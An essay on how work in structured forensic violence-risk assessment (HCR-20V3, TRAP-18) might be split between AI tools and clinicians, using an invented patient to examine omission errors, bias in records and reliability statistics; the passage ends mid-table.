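# Division of labour between AI and clinicians in structured risk assessment

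## How structured risk assessment works and what division of labour is proposed

Structured risk assessment is a method that psychologists and psychiatrists use to judge whether a person may become violent, reoffend or attempt suicide. The assessor works through a fixed list of risk factors that earlier research has linked to the outcome, looks for evidence of each one in records and interviews, and then forms an overall view. Much of this work is reading. In 2025, Acklin, Topping and colleagues suggested in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment* that artificial intelligence (AI) could help with the reading by organising the evidence and matching it to the risk factors. The clinician would still decide what the evidence means.

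These assessments feed into decisions about a person's liberty. The best-known instrument for assessing the risk of violence is the HCR-20V3, the third version of the Historical Clinical Risk Management-20. According to *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts* (2022), its developers intended it for deciding whether to admit people to a prison or secure hospital and whether to release them, and for monitoring them during their stay and under supervision in the community. Courts seldom question the results. The same review covered 546 cases from seven countries that mentioned some version of the HCR-20. Defence lawyers challenged it in 22 of those cases, and no court ruled the assessment inadmissible.

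Granting leave from hospital is a smaller decision than release, but clinicians make it far more often. In England and Wales, the responsible clinician, the professional in charge of a detained patient's care, needs the Secretary of State's consent before granting leave to a patient under special legal restrictions, according to the Ministry of Justice's *MHCS Leave Guidance*. The clinician lists the documents supporting the request on the ministry's *MHCS Leave Application Form*, which gives the HCR-20 as an example. Under RDaSH's *Leave Policy v1.2 Appendix 2* (2023), which applies in one English NHS trust, the clinician should reassess the risk before each instance of leave, even after consent, and stop the leave if there is any doubt.

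Mr A., an invented patient, is 38 and lives in a secure hospital, where his clinical team is considering him for leave. He has committed two assaults, both while he was psychotic and off his medication, and the last was four years ago. His 2,000-page file includes a night nurse's note that he threatened someone. A later review found that another patient had made the threat, but the note is still in the file.

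### Three approaches to the judgement

A clinician using unstructured judgement would read as much of that file as seemed useful, talk to Mr A., and give an opinion based on training and experience. This method lets clinicians consider anything that might matter, but it doesn't require them to look at the same facts or explain how they reached their conclusions. One who focuses on the four quiet years may recommend leave, while another who focuses on the assaults may refuse it.

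An actuarial instrument removes that freedom. The assessor codes each item by an explicit rule, and an algorithm adds or weights the codes to produce a score. Researchers have matched these scores to reoffending in an earlier group of people. Some instruments include factors that can change, but many consist mainly of historical factors. On one of those, Mr A. would score much the same today as he did four years ago. His team would learn how often people with similar records reoffended, but not what to watch for once he was outside the gate.

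Researchers in Canada developed structured professional judgement (SPJ) in the 1990s. They thought actuarial tools depended too much on the samples used to build them and were of too little use in planning treatment. Like those tools, SPJ uses a fixed list of factors, but it has no formula for combining them. Developers take the factors from the wider research literature and define each one so that different raters interpret it the same way, and the assessor may add factors specific to the case, as *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes. The assessor then uses their own judgement to weigh and combine the factors. Adding up the ratings and basing the conclusion on the total is against the HCR-20V3's guidelines, though some assessors have done much the same with the older version. Several of the court reports mentioned above gave a total score and the reoffending rate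 of people with similar scores.

How well SPJ works is disputed. In *The HCR-20 and violence risk assessment*, Silva (2020), who works in an English high-security hospital, argues that services expect far more of the instrument than it can deliver. He points out that national guidance from 2011 told clinicians not to use risk tools to predict suicide. He also unintentionally makes a practical case for machine help when he describes the workload. NHS England commissioners want an HCR-20 for every patient in secure services, updated every six months, and his psychologist colleagues spend "dozens of hours" reading notes to produce one.

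### The seven steps of the HCR-20V3

*Rating Sheet for Version 3 of the HCR-20* (Douglas, Hart and colleagues, 2013) lists the instrument's 20 risk factors on one page, in three groups. Ten are historical: violence, other antisocial behaviour, relationships, employment, substance use, major mental disorder, personality disorder, traumatic experiences, violent attitudes, and response to treatment or supervision. Five are clinical and concern the recent past: insight, violent ideation or intent, symptoms of major mental disorder, instability, and again response to treatment or supervision. The remaining five concern the future: professional services and plans, living situation, personal support, response to treatment or supervision, and stress or coping. *Predicting violence in female forensic inpatients with substance use disorders* describes the clinical factors as covering the last six months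 and the future factors as covering the next six.

The first step is to gather the case information. For Mr A., this means the 2,000 pages, interviews with him and perhaps his family, and the ward staff's observations. Some services put this evidence into a set form. Under The State Hospitals Board for Scotland's *The Assessment and Management of Violence and Sexual Violence Risk to Others* (2024), the assessor writes an "Evidence Document" that lists the available evidence for each risk factor and the precise source of each piece.

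In step two the assessor rates the presence of each factor as present, possibly or partially present, or not present. The assessor may also omit a factor when there isn't enough reliable information, which happens fairly often in practice. Minoudis, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a modified procedure for rating the presence of HCR-20 V3*, studied 225 men in English prisons and secure hospitals, and 37 of them lacked at least one rating, because clinicians sometimes had no case history. Most of Mr A.'s historical ratings are easy. He has been violent and he has a major mental disorder. Violent ideation or intent is harder to rate, because the rating may depend on the night nurse's note if the note falls within the rating period. The note also affects how recently Mr A. can be said to have been violent, because the developers count a threat of bodily harm as violence. If the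 note postdates the second assault, anyone who believed it would have to conclude that he had been violent within the past four years.

The third step, relevance, was new in version three. The assessor rates how much each factor matters for this person as low, moderate or high. Minoudis and colleagues define relevance as the factor's supposed causal role in the person's violence or in obstructing management of the risk. Mr A. may have a poor employment record that had nothing to do with either assault. The employment factor would then be present but of low relevance, while his history of stopping treatment would be present and highly relevant.

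After completing the ratings, the assessor writes a formulation, a theory of why this person has been violent and might be again. A first formulation for Mr A. might be that he becomes dangerous when his psychosis returns, which happens when he stops his medication. A useful formulation would also explain why he stopped on both occasions. If he stopped because of side effects, he would need a different plan than if he believed he was cured, and the ratings don't record his reasons.

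The risk scenarios come from the formulation and briefly describe what violence might look like if it happened. At the State Hospital, they cover the nature of the violence, the people most at risk, the likely severity, and the circumstances that would raise or lower the danger. One scenario for Mr A. might be that he misses doses during a long leave, falls ill over several weeks and attacks somebody he has come to fear.

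Step six turns the scenarios into risk management recommendations, which the State Hospital sorts into treatment, monitoring, supervision and victim safety planning. Staff might watch Mr A. take his tablets, send a nurse with him on the first few outings, and cancel leave if he refused a dose.

The assessor finishes by rating the risk of future violence, serious physical harm and imminent violence as low, moderate or high, and setting a date for reassessment. The rating for future violence also indicates how much priority the case needs. The developers advise reassessing at least every 6 to 12 months, or sooner after an important change in the case, such as the start of unsupervised leave. The sheet has no box for a decision about leave. According to the Priory Group's *Leave of absence under section 17 and revocation of leave*, that decision in England and Wales belongs to the responsible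 clinician, who can delegate it only to the clinician covering their absence.

### Kappa, ICC and AUC

Kappa is one of three statistics that recur in studies of these steps, whether the rater is a person or a machine. It measures how far two raters agree on categories beyond what chance would produce, and is calculated as κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two psychologists mark each of Mr A.'s 20 factors as present or absent, each marks 15 present, and they agree on 16. Chance alone would produce 62.5 per cent agreement, so their 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.47.

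The equivalent measure for scores is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the people assessed rather than from differences between raters and other error, and 1 is again perfect. Across 17 evaluations of the HCR-20V3, most ICCs were in the 0.70s and 0.80s, according to *Violence Risk Assessment with the HCR-20V3 in Legal Contexts*.

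The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well scores predict violence, as the chance that a randomly chosen person who later became violent had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. In one study of 99 Canadian forensic inpatients, HCR-20V3 total scores reached an AUC of 0.76 for predicting aggression in hospital.

Silva objects that the AUC has little bearing on practice when violence is rare, and a simple calculation supports his objection. If 50 of 1,000 patients will be violent, a yes-or-no test that correctly flags 70 per cent of those 50 and wrongly flags 30 per cent of the other 950 has an AUC of 0.70. It flags 320 people, 285 of whom would not be violent.

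To calculate a total, researchers recode the presence ratings from step two as 0, 1 and 2 and add them up, so a good figure often covers little beyond that step. *The empirical evidence base for the use of the HCR-20* found 21 studies of version three. Eighteen examined the presence of risk factors, and none examined scenario planning or management.

### The proposal, and where its line falls

Acklin and colleagues briefly propose a division of labour at the start of a small experiment in which ChatGPT-4o coded one case on the TRAP-18 (the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol, an SPJ instrument with 8 warning behaviours and 10 longer-standing characteristics). They write that AI can assist in "evidence coding and organization", citing a 2024 work by Richardson, but that within any SPJ framework "the weighting and integration of the risk variables are the obligation of the professional".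 They don't argue for the second claim, perhaps because it is nearly true by definition, since an SPJ instrument that left the weighting to a model would be close to an actuarial one.

The wording fits some of the seven steps easily. Organising evidence is most of step one, although somebody still has to interview Mr A., and the researchers treat interviews as material that a person supplies to the system. Relevance rating is the same as weighting, and formulation is the same as integration, so steps three and four stay with the clinician, as do the final opinions, which rest on both. The wording does not mention scenarios or management plans. These are based on the formulation, which is a reason to leave them to the clinician too, but the researchers suggest testing whether AI could propose ways of managing a case.

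Rating whether each item is present, which is step two, falls on the border between AI's work and the clinician's. "Coding" in the experiment meant marking each item present, absent or unknown, so the proposal as worded allows AI to assist with this step. Some of the work is clerical. *Discriminative and predictive validity of risk assessment measures for women incarcerated* describes how clinicians in the prisons of Victoria, Australia, complete the ten historical factors from the file alone, and only women who score 8 or more out of 20 go on to a full assessment. It takes little training to see from the record that Mr A. has assaulted two people, but to judge whether he has insight into his illness, an assessor would want to hear him talk about it.

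A system that retrieved the night nurse's note but missed the later review might rate violent ideation as present and cite an apparently good source. If it retrieved both, the clinician or the system would still have to decide which to believe. That decision requires judgement, though it isn't weighting in the proposal's sense, because it concerns whether a fact is true rather than how much a risk factor counts. A mistake would appear in the formulation as a finding.

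Acklin and colleagues recommend a procedure that is more cautious than their wording. The human evaluator reviews the case and codes every item before giving anything to the AI, then compares the two sets of ratings, runs the AI several more times to check whether its answers are consistent, and only then reaches a final determination. The AI is therefore a second rater and saves the clinician no reading or coding. Later in the paper, however, they say they can easily imagine an app with "direct output of risk determinations and management propositions" once the AI has proved a reliable coder. They would keep a critical human evaluator to correct its errors, but the app would perform steps six and seven, and it is hard to see what would then remain of the professional's obligation to integrate.

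Other writers divide the work differently, and hospitals already divided it among their own staff before AI was involved. At the State Hospital, an assistant psychologist helps with the file review, the only task named for that role. The assistant therefore stops before presence rating, whereas under the 2025 wording the helper may go on to that step. A qualified assessor, who should normally have done at least five cases under supervision, completes the evidence document and the risk profile. The psychologist and the clinical team reach conclusions about overall risk together, and the patient's responsible medical officer signs the final version. As a check on the file review, the State Hospitals Board for Scotland expects team members to study the evidence document before they meet and to tell its author about any newly identified records. If an assistant had copied out the night nurse's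 note and overlooked the review, somebody who knew Mr A. would have a chance to notice.

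## Gathering and organising the evidence

Gathering and organising evidence for a risk assessment involves five tasks: finding the relevant documents, extracting facts from them, arranging the facts in a chronology, summarising them, and interviewing the person being assessed. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next words, can attempt all five, but a clinician can catch its mistakes far more easily in some tasks than in others.

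In *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Hudon (2026), of Montreal's Philippe-Pinel institute of forensic psychiatry, bases what to delegate on how easily the work can be checked. He would let AI organise documents, build chronologies, transcribe interviews and write structured summaries, because an expert can verify and undo that work. He would leave judgements about credibility, causation and risk to the expert. One of his safeguards is to link every statement in the AI's output to the exact record it came from.

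### The five tasks and how to check them

Finding documents comes first because Mr A.'s file is too long for some models to take in at once. Models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words averaging about three-quarters of an English word. At 300 words a page, his 2,000 pages come to roughly 800,000 tokens. Software commonly handles this by cutting the file into passages and converting each one into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. It converts the clinician's question the same way and gives the model only the closest matches.

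If the clinician searches for recent threats, the search should find the night nurse's note. It might miss the later review if that was filed as an incident form about patient identification and contains no word like "threat". The clinician can check whether each document returned is relevant, but would have to look through the rest of the file to learn what the search missed.

To extract facts, the clinician gives the model a form with fields such as each drug's name, dose, dates and page number. Anyone can check an entry by turning to that page. In 2025, Petroni and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract clinical and other variables from forensic experts' reports. Hudon describes this as a case study that showed the method was feasible, and lists no error rates or human comparison for it. The experts had also already decided what to include in their reports, whereas a model working on Mr A.'s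 file would start from the raw notes.

Extraction can work better for some groups than for others. *Large Language Models Accurately Identify People Who Inject Drugs* (2026) tested classifiers that searched an Australian hospital's discharge summaries for injecting drug use, which would count towards the HCR-20V3's substance use factor. The study checked its best classifier for differences by age, sex, and Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander identification, and accepted a ratio between groups of 0.80 to 1.25. A system that found 90 per cent of the men who inject drugs and 75 per cent of the women would still pass, with a ratio of 0.83, although it would miss women two and a half times as often as men.

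Clinical records often give two dates for an event, when it happened and when somebody wrote it down. A model that confuses them when building a chronology could place an old assault in the past six months. It could also count one event several times. If a police report, an admission note and a tribunal report each describe Mr A.'s second assault in different words, the chronology could show four assaults instead of two. With source links, the clinician can compare the three entries and see that they describe the same event. Omissions are harder to spot, because four years with no incidents listed look the same whether nothing happened or the search missed the incident reports.

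A summary is even harder to check, because the model selects which facts to include as well as how to phrase them. A clinician can find a statement that the record does not support, often called a hallucination, by following its link back to the record. A relevant fact that the summary omits has no link to follow. Hudon calls omission arguably the most dangerous documentation error in forensic work, because the text still reads smoothly without the missing fact. Yet he counts summarising among the tasks an expert can verify. He recommends comparing every material statement with the underlying documents, which would catch unsupported statements but miss omissions, because finding those requires someone to start from the file and check whether the summary includes the relevant facts.

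Unlike the other four tasks, interviewing creates evidence. A clinician can check a transcript against a recording, but the recording won't contain answers to questions the system failed to ask.

### Error rates in machine summaries

Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries*, compared GPT-4 Turbo with doctors at writing the narrative part of discharge summaries. They randomly selected 100 hospital stays of three to six days at the University of California, San Francisco, and had the model write a narrative for each from the notes. Twenty-two physicians assessed the model's version and the doctor's original without knowing which was which. Fourteen of them also checked both versions for errors against the full set of notes.

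GPT-4 Turbo's narratives contained an average of 0.23 unsupported statements, against 0.31 in the doctors' narratives, a difference that could be due to chance. The difference in omissions was clearer, with an average of 1.75 per narrative for the model and 0.86 for the doctors. The reviewers thought that six of the model's errors and five of the doctors' could have caused permanent harm or worse. All of these were omissions except one of the model's.

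The reviewers gave both versions similar marks for overall quality, 3.67 out of 5 for the model and 3.77 for the doctors, though they found the model's less comprehensive. It would have been hard to tell from the overall marks that one version left out twice as much. Some of the doctors' unsupported statements may have been true, because a doctor who has treated the patient can know things that nobody wrote down. The same would apply to a clinician who has worked with Mr A. for years.

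GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023, and an earlier version of GPT-4 did poorly even on short texts. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025), Williams and colleagues had that earlier version summarise 100 emergency department notes averaging about 800 words. According to Hudon, 42 per cent of the summaries had at least one unsupported statement and 47 per cent had at least one omission. The preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models for Drafting Emergency Department Discharge Summaries*, traces most of the unsupported statements either to details that the hospital had blanked out to protect patients' identities or to invented follow-up advice. A hospital using its own complete records would avoid the first problem, so the 42 per cent may overstate how often unsupported statements would appear in practice.

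Unsupported statements were much rarer in a later test. Eleven hospital doctors at Stanford used a system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro for 10 weeks, according to TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. The pilot ran in the summer of 2025, and Grolleau and colleagues published the results in May 2026. Hudon reports that 2 of 100 summaries contained unsupported statements and 25 contained omissions. Doctors reviewed the summaries, but there were no human-written ones for comparison, so we can't tell whether the doctors' own summaries would have contained omissions more or less often.

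Some omissions depend on how people set a system up. The Stanford pilot used a workflow called MedAgentBrief. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* compared it with a single prompt by checking how many key facts appeared in the summaries. The workflow scored higher with every model tested, though it cost more to run. This method checks for omissions, but it needs a list of the facts that should appear. A hospital could prepare such lists for old cases, but for a new case somebody would first have to read the file, which is the work the summary is supposed to save.

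Ambient AI systems can also draft a record of a consultation from what is said, which makes them relevant to interviews. Hudon reports that Taylor and colleagues (2026) found errors that risked harm in 19 of 356 such notes (5.3 per cent), again without a human comparison. Omissions were the most common error there too.

These systems should not be ranked by their figures, because the studies measured errors differently. Williams and colleagues averaged the errors per narrative, the Stanford figures are for summaries with at least one error, and the ambient figure is only for notes with a potentially harmful error. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review from September 2026, found incompatible denominators across the field and concluded that the evidence was too mixed for stable conclusions about safety. In all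 three summary studies, though, omissions outnumbered unsupported statements.

All of these studies used general medical records or consultations, which are very different from Mr A.'s file. Williams and colleagues excluded any hospital stay with more than 31,000 tokens of notes, and Mr A.'s file is about 26 times that length. Newer models accept much longer inputs, but a model can process a whole file and still omit a fact on page 1,400. A risk assessment also covers years of notes by people who sometimes contradict each other, whereas a discharge summary covers a few days. Hudon therefore wants each organisation to test its system on historical or mock files before using it on a live case. He wants the tests to include cases with conflicting accounts and poor records, and the organisation to decide beforehand what failure rate it will accept.

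### What a 3 per cent omission rate means

Small error rates add up over a long list of facts. Suppose Mr A.'s file contains 40 facts that matter to his risk, and a summary has a 3 per cent chance of omitting each one, independently of the others. Hudon lists a similar overall omission rate, 3.45 per cent, for a structured GPT-4 workflow that Asgari and colleagues tested in 2025. The chance that a summary includes all 40 facts is 0.97^40, or about 0.30. So about 70 per cent of summaries would omit at least one relevant fact, and the average summary would omit 1.2. To reduce that share to 10 per cent, the omission rate for each fact would have to fall to about 0.26 per cent.

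Real omissions are unlikely to be independent. If the search fails to open one folder, the summary will omit every fact that appears only in that folder. In the extreme case, the average omission rate would still be 3 per cent, but 3 per cent of summaries would lose all 40 facts and the other 97 per cent would be complete.

Omissions may also be concentrated in a few facts that are hard to find. Mr A.'s diagnosis probably appears on hundreds of pages, and a summary is very unlikely to miss it. The review that cleared him of the threat may appear only once. Suppose 38 of the facts are always included and each of the other two has a 60 per cent chance of being left out. The average omission rate is again 3 per cent, but 84 per cent of summaries now lack at least one of those two facts.

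This limits how much a second run can help. If the search can't match the review to the question, it will probably fail both times, leaving the clinician with two summaries that agree and are both wrong about the threat. If the two runs' errors were independent, the chance of both dropping a particular fact would be 0.09 per cent, and only about 3.5 per cent of pairs would have any of the 40 facts missing from both runs. Acklin and colleagues recommend repeated runs as a test of consistency, but a system can pass that test while making the same omission every time.

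Spot checks have a similar weakness. A clinician who read a random 100 of the 2,000 pages could estimate how often the summary leaves things out, but would have only a one in twenty chance of seeing a particular one-page review.

### Selecting facts already gives them weight

Acklin and colleagues propose leaving the weighting of evidence to the professional, but an AI system that summarises a file does some of that weighting when it selects which facts to include. Reducing 2,000 pages to two means deciding that most of their content doesn't need the clinician's attention. A fact left out of the summary has no weight in the judgement unless the clinician finds it some other way.

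The order and wording of the facts that remain can also affect how much weight readers give them. Hudon points out that forensic reports persuade partly through tone, sequence and emphasis. "Two assaults, the last four years ago" and "four years without violence since he resumed medication" could both accurately describe Mr A, but a leave panel might well react differently to them.

Whoever writes the summary has to choose how to report the misattributed threat. One option is to report only the night nurse's note. The statement would link to the correct source, and a reviewer who followed the link would find that the note supports it. A test that counts unsupported statements would also pass it, because such tests compare the summary with the record and assume the record is correct. Williams and colleagues used the hospital notes as their reference in this way, so their method would not have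 counted it as an error if the model had faithfully copied a note that was wrong.

The summary could also omit both the note and the review. That seems fair to Mr A., but the clinician would then not know that staff had once wrongly accused him, which might explain why he distrusts them. The summary could instead state that he did not make the threat, and so accept the review's conclusion on the clinician's behalf. Reporting both documents, with their dates, commits the writer to the least, but it takes the most space, and doing so for every disputed entry in a long file would soon make the summary long. Hudon's division leaves the choice between the note and the review to the expert, as a judgement of credibility, but a system that writes a brief summary can hardly avoid making that choice itself.

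Copying within the record adds to the problem. Suppose each month somebody writes Mr A.'s progress report by editing the previous one, so that the threat appears in 30 documents and the correction in one. A search for threats would return many documents that seem to confirm it. A model asked for the main themes of the file might emphasise the incident because it comes up so often. All 30 entries would trace back to one nurse on one night, but the system would discover this only by tracing the wording to its origin.

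A good objection to this argument is that, if every selection of facts is weighting, the assistant psychologists who review files at the State Hospital in Scotland are weighting risk factors too, as is any clinician who asks a colleague for the relevant letters. Nobody treats that as handing over the judgement. SPJ also leaves the searcher less choice, because they must look for evidence on every factor in its fixed list, including those that seem unimportant. The clinician can always go back to the file and correct a poor selection.

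The objection is stronger for some outputs than for others. An index of every incident report in date order discards almost nothing, so it hardly counts as weighting. A list of evidence under each of the 20 factors discards more, though requiring every disputed entry to appear beside the record that contradicts it would limit the loss. A one-page narrative discards nearly everything. The wording of Acklin and colleagues' proposal could cover all of these, so it is a poor guide to how much of the judgement the clinician keeps. Going back to the file is also a weak protection if clinicians seldom do so, as later evidence on checking suggests.

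### Judgements and bias in the record

Even a complete and accurate index would pass on the opinions of the people who wrote the documents. "Mr A. was hostile at handover" is one nurse's interpretation, worded as an observation, and another nurse might have called him frightened. The file also contains earlier risk ratings. A system searching for evidence of risk will find them and may present these old opinions as new evidence.

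Research at the Centre for Addiction and Mental Health (CAMH) in Toronto suggests that nurses' ratings of the risk of violence are less accurate for Black patients, people admitted by police and people in unstable housing. Dharma, Bondy and colleagues studied 7,424 patients who came in through its emergency department and had 12,650 acute stays between May 2016 and May 2022, according to Psychiatric News (2024). They found these gaps in accuracy before adjusting for other differences between the patients, which may explain part of the gaps.

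A larger CAMH study of more than 17,000 inpatients, published in *npj Mental Health Research* in 2026, found higher false-positive rates for Black and Middle Eastern patients, for men, and for people brought in by police. The false-positive rate is the share of patients wrongly flagged as likely to become violent, among all those who did not. A flag can affect the record long after the period it was meant for, because staff may watch a flagged patient more closely and write down more of what he does. The next assessor's search will then return more entries about him than about a patient who was watched less closely. A source link would show where each entry came from, but not that closer observation had produced more entries.

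The model may add bias of its own. Hudon cites a 2024 evaluation in which researchers changed the race, ethnicity or gender of patients in clinical cases and found that GPT-4's responses changed too. A hospital could run a similar test on its summaries by altering those details in a mock file and checking whether the system selects different facts. This would help to expose bias in the selection but would not address bias already in the notes.

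### Clinicians also omit and misread

Defenders of AI help can fairly point out that without it, a tired clinician has to read the same file. Clinicians skim, lose their place, and remember an alarming entry but forget the dull one that corrected it. The doctors in the San Francisco study left out an average of 0.86 relevant facts per narrative, even though the hospital stays lasted less than a week. According to *Expert-Rated Documentary Quality of AI-Assisted Hospital Discharge Reports* (2026), more than 15 years of research has found that conventional discharge reports are often incomplete. In an interview with Stanford (2026), Grolleau said of medical records in general that there is "just too much for any human to process".

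Human selection can also be hard to trace. A forensic assessor combines records, test results, observations and legal documents into one account. *Large language model approach to uncover reasoning patterns in forensic psychiatric assessment* (2026) describes how hard it is to tell which of these most influenced the conclusion. A source-linked list from a machine might be easier to audit than a psychologist's handwritten notes. Hudon similarly argues that AI should be compared with a real expert, who also omits facts and looks for confirmation of a first impression.

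This reply rebuts any argument that clinicians should reject machine summaries simply because they contain errors, but it doesn't show that machines make fewer errors than clinicians. In the one direct comparison described here, GPT-4 Turbo left out about twice as many facts as the doctors did. That model is now old, and the doctors were writing about recent stays on their own service, an advantage that a forensic assessor may lack. The result might be reversed on a 2,000-page file, because people tire and may never reach the last volume, but the study can't show this because it covered short hospital stays.

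An AI system can also repeat the same error across many patients. Two psychologists who read Mr A.'s file separately will probably miss different things, and may recover some of them by discussing the file. If a whole hospital uses one system that tends to miss corrections on incident forms, every patient with such a correction is exposed to the same mistake.

A clinician and a machine may do better together than two runs of one model, provided they read the records separately. The clinician could notice that a review is missing from the machine's list, and the machine might find a letter the clinician skipped. The procedure Acklin and colleagues recommend keeps this advantage because the evaluator finishes before consulting the AI. But a service that adopts AI to save hours of reading will want the machine to go first, and then the clinician may never open the documents it missed.

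### What an interview adds to the file

A file can show that Mr A. stopped his medication twice, but it may not show why unless somebody asked him at the time. In an interview, he can explain his reasons. The clinician can ask what he would do if the side effects came back, or raise a contradiction and see how he responds. The clinician can also observe whether he seems suspicious or confused that day.

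In *Large language models for psychosocial risk assessment*, Vowels, Vohra and colleagues (2026) recruited 180 people online with past experience of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, violence from a partner, or substance misuse. They turned each person's questionnaire answers into a short case description and gave it to GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. Both models named the right type of risk every time, but the task was easy because each description contained only one type.

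GPT-4's severity ratings matched the participants' own in 84 per cent of cases, and Claude's in 81 per cent. Agreement was lowest for suicidality and self-harm. The reported kappas, 0.87 and 0.84, are higher than the raw agreement, which is impossible for ordinary kappa. They may be weighted kappas, which give partial credit for near misses and so aren't comparable with ordinary ones.

In the second study, 111 of the participants returned to read the description of their own case and one model's response to it. Of these, 86.5 per cent agreed with the actions the model suggested, and about 71 per cent felt understood. They rated the descriptions less favourably, giving them an average of 3.16 out of 5 for accuracy. The researchers had written the descriptions from the participants' own answers, using GPT-4 to help with style and detail. Even with a short text and a cooperative source, people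 recognised themselves only moderately well. Mr A. might also find his file only moderately accurate, and an interview gives him the chance to say so.

The third study came closest to an interview. Vowels and colleagues used Amanda, a counselling chatbot built on GPT-4o, and added a second GPT-4o system that monitored the conversation for signs of risk. When it detected any, a third system took over with a fixed set of questions. Research assistants played 40 users based on the earlier participants, using prepared answers. The chatbot covered 100 per cent of the required questions about suicide and self-harm, 95 per cent about partner violence and 87 per cent about substance misuse.

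The chatbot skipped some questions, which left gaps in the evidence. When one simulated user said she was frightened in her relationship, it began offering support and did not finish the assessment. When others said they no longer used a substance, it sometimes moved on without asking when they had stopped. If Mr A. told such a system that he now takes his tablets, and it didn't ask how long he had been taking them or what had changed his mind, his reassuring statement would be of little use to the clinician. The researchers suggest having the system check that every required question has been answered before the conversation moves on. That would catch the missing date, but it wouldn't help the system detect that an answer sounded rehearsed.

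No clinician conducted the same interviews for comparison, and no patient took part. The assistants had no reason to hide anything from the chatbot, whereas a detained man who wants leave may have several. Vowels and colleagues say these systems could help gather structured information and do preliminary triage under supervision, but should not make decisions about risk on their own. A chatbot might, for example, take a basic medication history from Mr A. before the psychologist sees him.

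In a more modest arrangement, the clinician conducts the interview and software transcribes it. The clinician can check doubtful passages against the recording, but would still need to note a long silence or a change of manner, which a transcript may not capture. Hudon stresses that people undergoing a forensic evaluation must be told its purpose and the limits of confidentiality. Using an outside company's software can change those limits, and some patients may say less once they know it is being used.

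An interview can also help the clinician find records that the search of the file missed. When asked about the night of the supposed threat, Mr A. may say that another patient made it and that the ward looked into it afterwards. He could be lying, but the clinician now knows that there may be a review to look for, and roughly when someone would have written it.

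## Rating whether a risk factor is present

An assessor rates whether a risk factor is present by comparing the facts of the case with the factor's written definition. The file can show what happened, but the assessor has to decide whether it meets the definition. Two assessors could agree on every fact about Mr A. and still rate him differently because they interpret a definition differently. A factor can also be present but have little to do with someone's risk, so rating it as present is not an overall judgement of risk.

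Some factors need little interpretation. Mr A.'s two assaults are enough to rate the HCR-20V3's violence factor as present, but insight is harder to rate. Suppose he tells the psychologist that he takes his tablets because he won't get leave otherwise. One assessor might conclude that he doesn't believe he is ill, and another that he understands very well what happens when he stops. A search could find the remark in a transcript, but somebody would still have to decide what it shows about his insight.

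Even a rating of violence depends on how the instrument defines it. The TRAP-18 item for criminal violence mainly concerns planned or predatory acts such as armed robbery. If Mr A. hit out in fear while psychotic, violence would be present on the HCR-20V3, but criminal violence would probably be absent on the TRAP-18. A system that matched the word "assault" to any item about violence would get the TRAP-18 rating wrong.

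Another TRAP-18 item, changes in thinking and emotion, requires much more inference from the record. The assessor has to judge whether the person has stopped arguing and started preaching, and whether anger has turned into contempt or disgust. This requires comparing the person's tone at different times, perhaps from a handful of emails.

### How far human raters agree

Minoudis and colleagues provide a useful benchmark for rating from records. In their study, clinicians rated the men on the HCR-20V3 after interviewing them, observing them and reading their files. A researcher then rated 23 of the men, chosen at random, from their electronic records alone, without seeing the clinicians' ratings. An AI system working from the same records would be in the researcher's position.

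The ICC was higher for violence (0.80) than for insight (0.70), as one would expect, but other factors don't fit this pattern. Violent attitudes reached 0.90, while substance use, which sounds more factual, had the lowest ICC at 0.64. These estimates are rough because they come from 23 cases, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for insight runs from 0.23 to 0.88. The article's text reports ICCs above 0.9 for 16 of the 20 factors, but its table shows only five.

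These ratings used a new seven-point scale, from not present (0) to definitely present (6), with a written definition for each point. On the usual three-point scale, the men averaged 1.95 out of 2 for violence, so the rating barely distinguished between them. On the seven-point scale, they averaged 4.53 out of 6 and varied much more. A finer scale might show a slight improvement in Mr A.'s insight since his last review, when his problems with insight would be rated partially present both times on the usual scale. But the study did not test whether the new scale detects change. It also can't show that finer ratings predict violence better, because it counted violence from the six months before the ratings. Two of the study's nine authors receive royalties from the HCR-20V3.

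Choosing between a 3 and a 4 for insight takes more interpretation than choosing between present and absent. A language model will produce a number on either scale even if it can't distinguish between the points.

### The ChatGPT-4o experiment

The experiment by Acklin and colleagues used a disguised real case. Mr Z., a man in his sixties with a history of psychosis, had emailed threats to bomb a courthouse, several universities and a medical centre while angry about his divorce. He told the FBI he did not intend to bomb anybody, and the agents concluded that he lacked the means.

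ChatGPT-4o could describe the TRAP-18 from its training but got the indicators wrong. The researchers therefore wrote a 2,430-word teaching guide that defined all 18 items. They gave the model the guide and a 2,850-word account of the case, and asked it to rate each item and justify the rating with evidence. Two of the researchers, a senior forensic psychologist and a linguist who had used the TRAP-18 in casework, rated the same account independently.

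The psychologist took 3 hours and the linguist 2.5, while ChatGPT-4o took less than two minutes. These times exclude writing the guide and condensing the case. Mr A.'s file is about 210 times as long as the account of Mr Z., so the experiment tested rating after someone else had gathered the relevant information.

All three raters agreed on all eight warning behaviours (kappa = 1.0). They marked three as present: fixation, leakage (telling a third party about an intention to do harm) and a directly communicated threat. Most of these ratings required little inference from the account, which quoted the threatening emails and stated that Mr Z. had no access to weapons.

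Agreement was lower on the ten longer-standing characteristics. The raters disagreed on five of them:

| Characteristic | Psychologist | Linguist | ChatGPT-4o, original wording | ChatGPT-4o, item 3 reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Failure to affiliate with a group | Absent | Absent | Present | Absent |
| 4. Dependence on virtual community | Absent | Present | Absent | Unknown |
| 6. Changes in thinking and emotion | Absent | Absent | Present | Present |
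| 7. Failure of sexually intimate pair bonding | Present | Absent | Present | Present |
| 10. History of criminal violence | Absent | Absent | Absent | Present |

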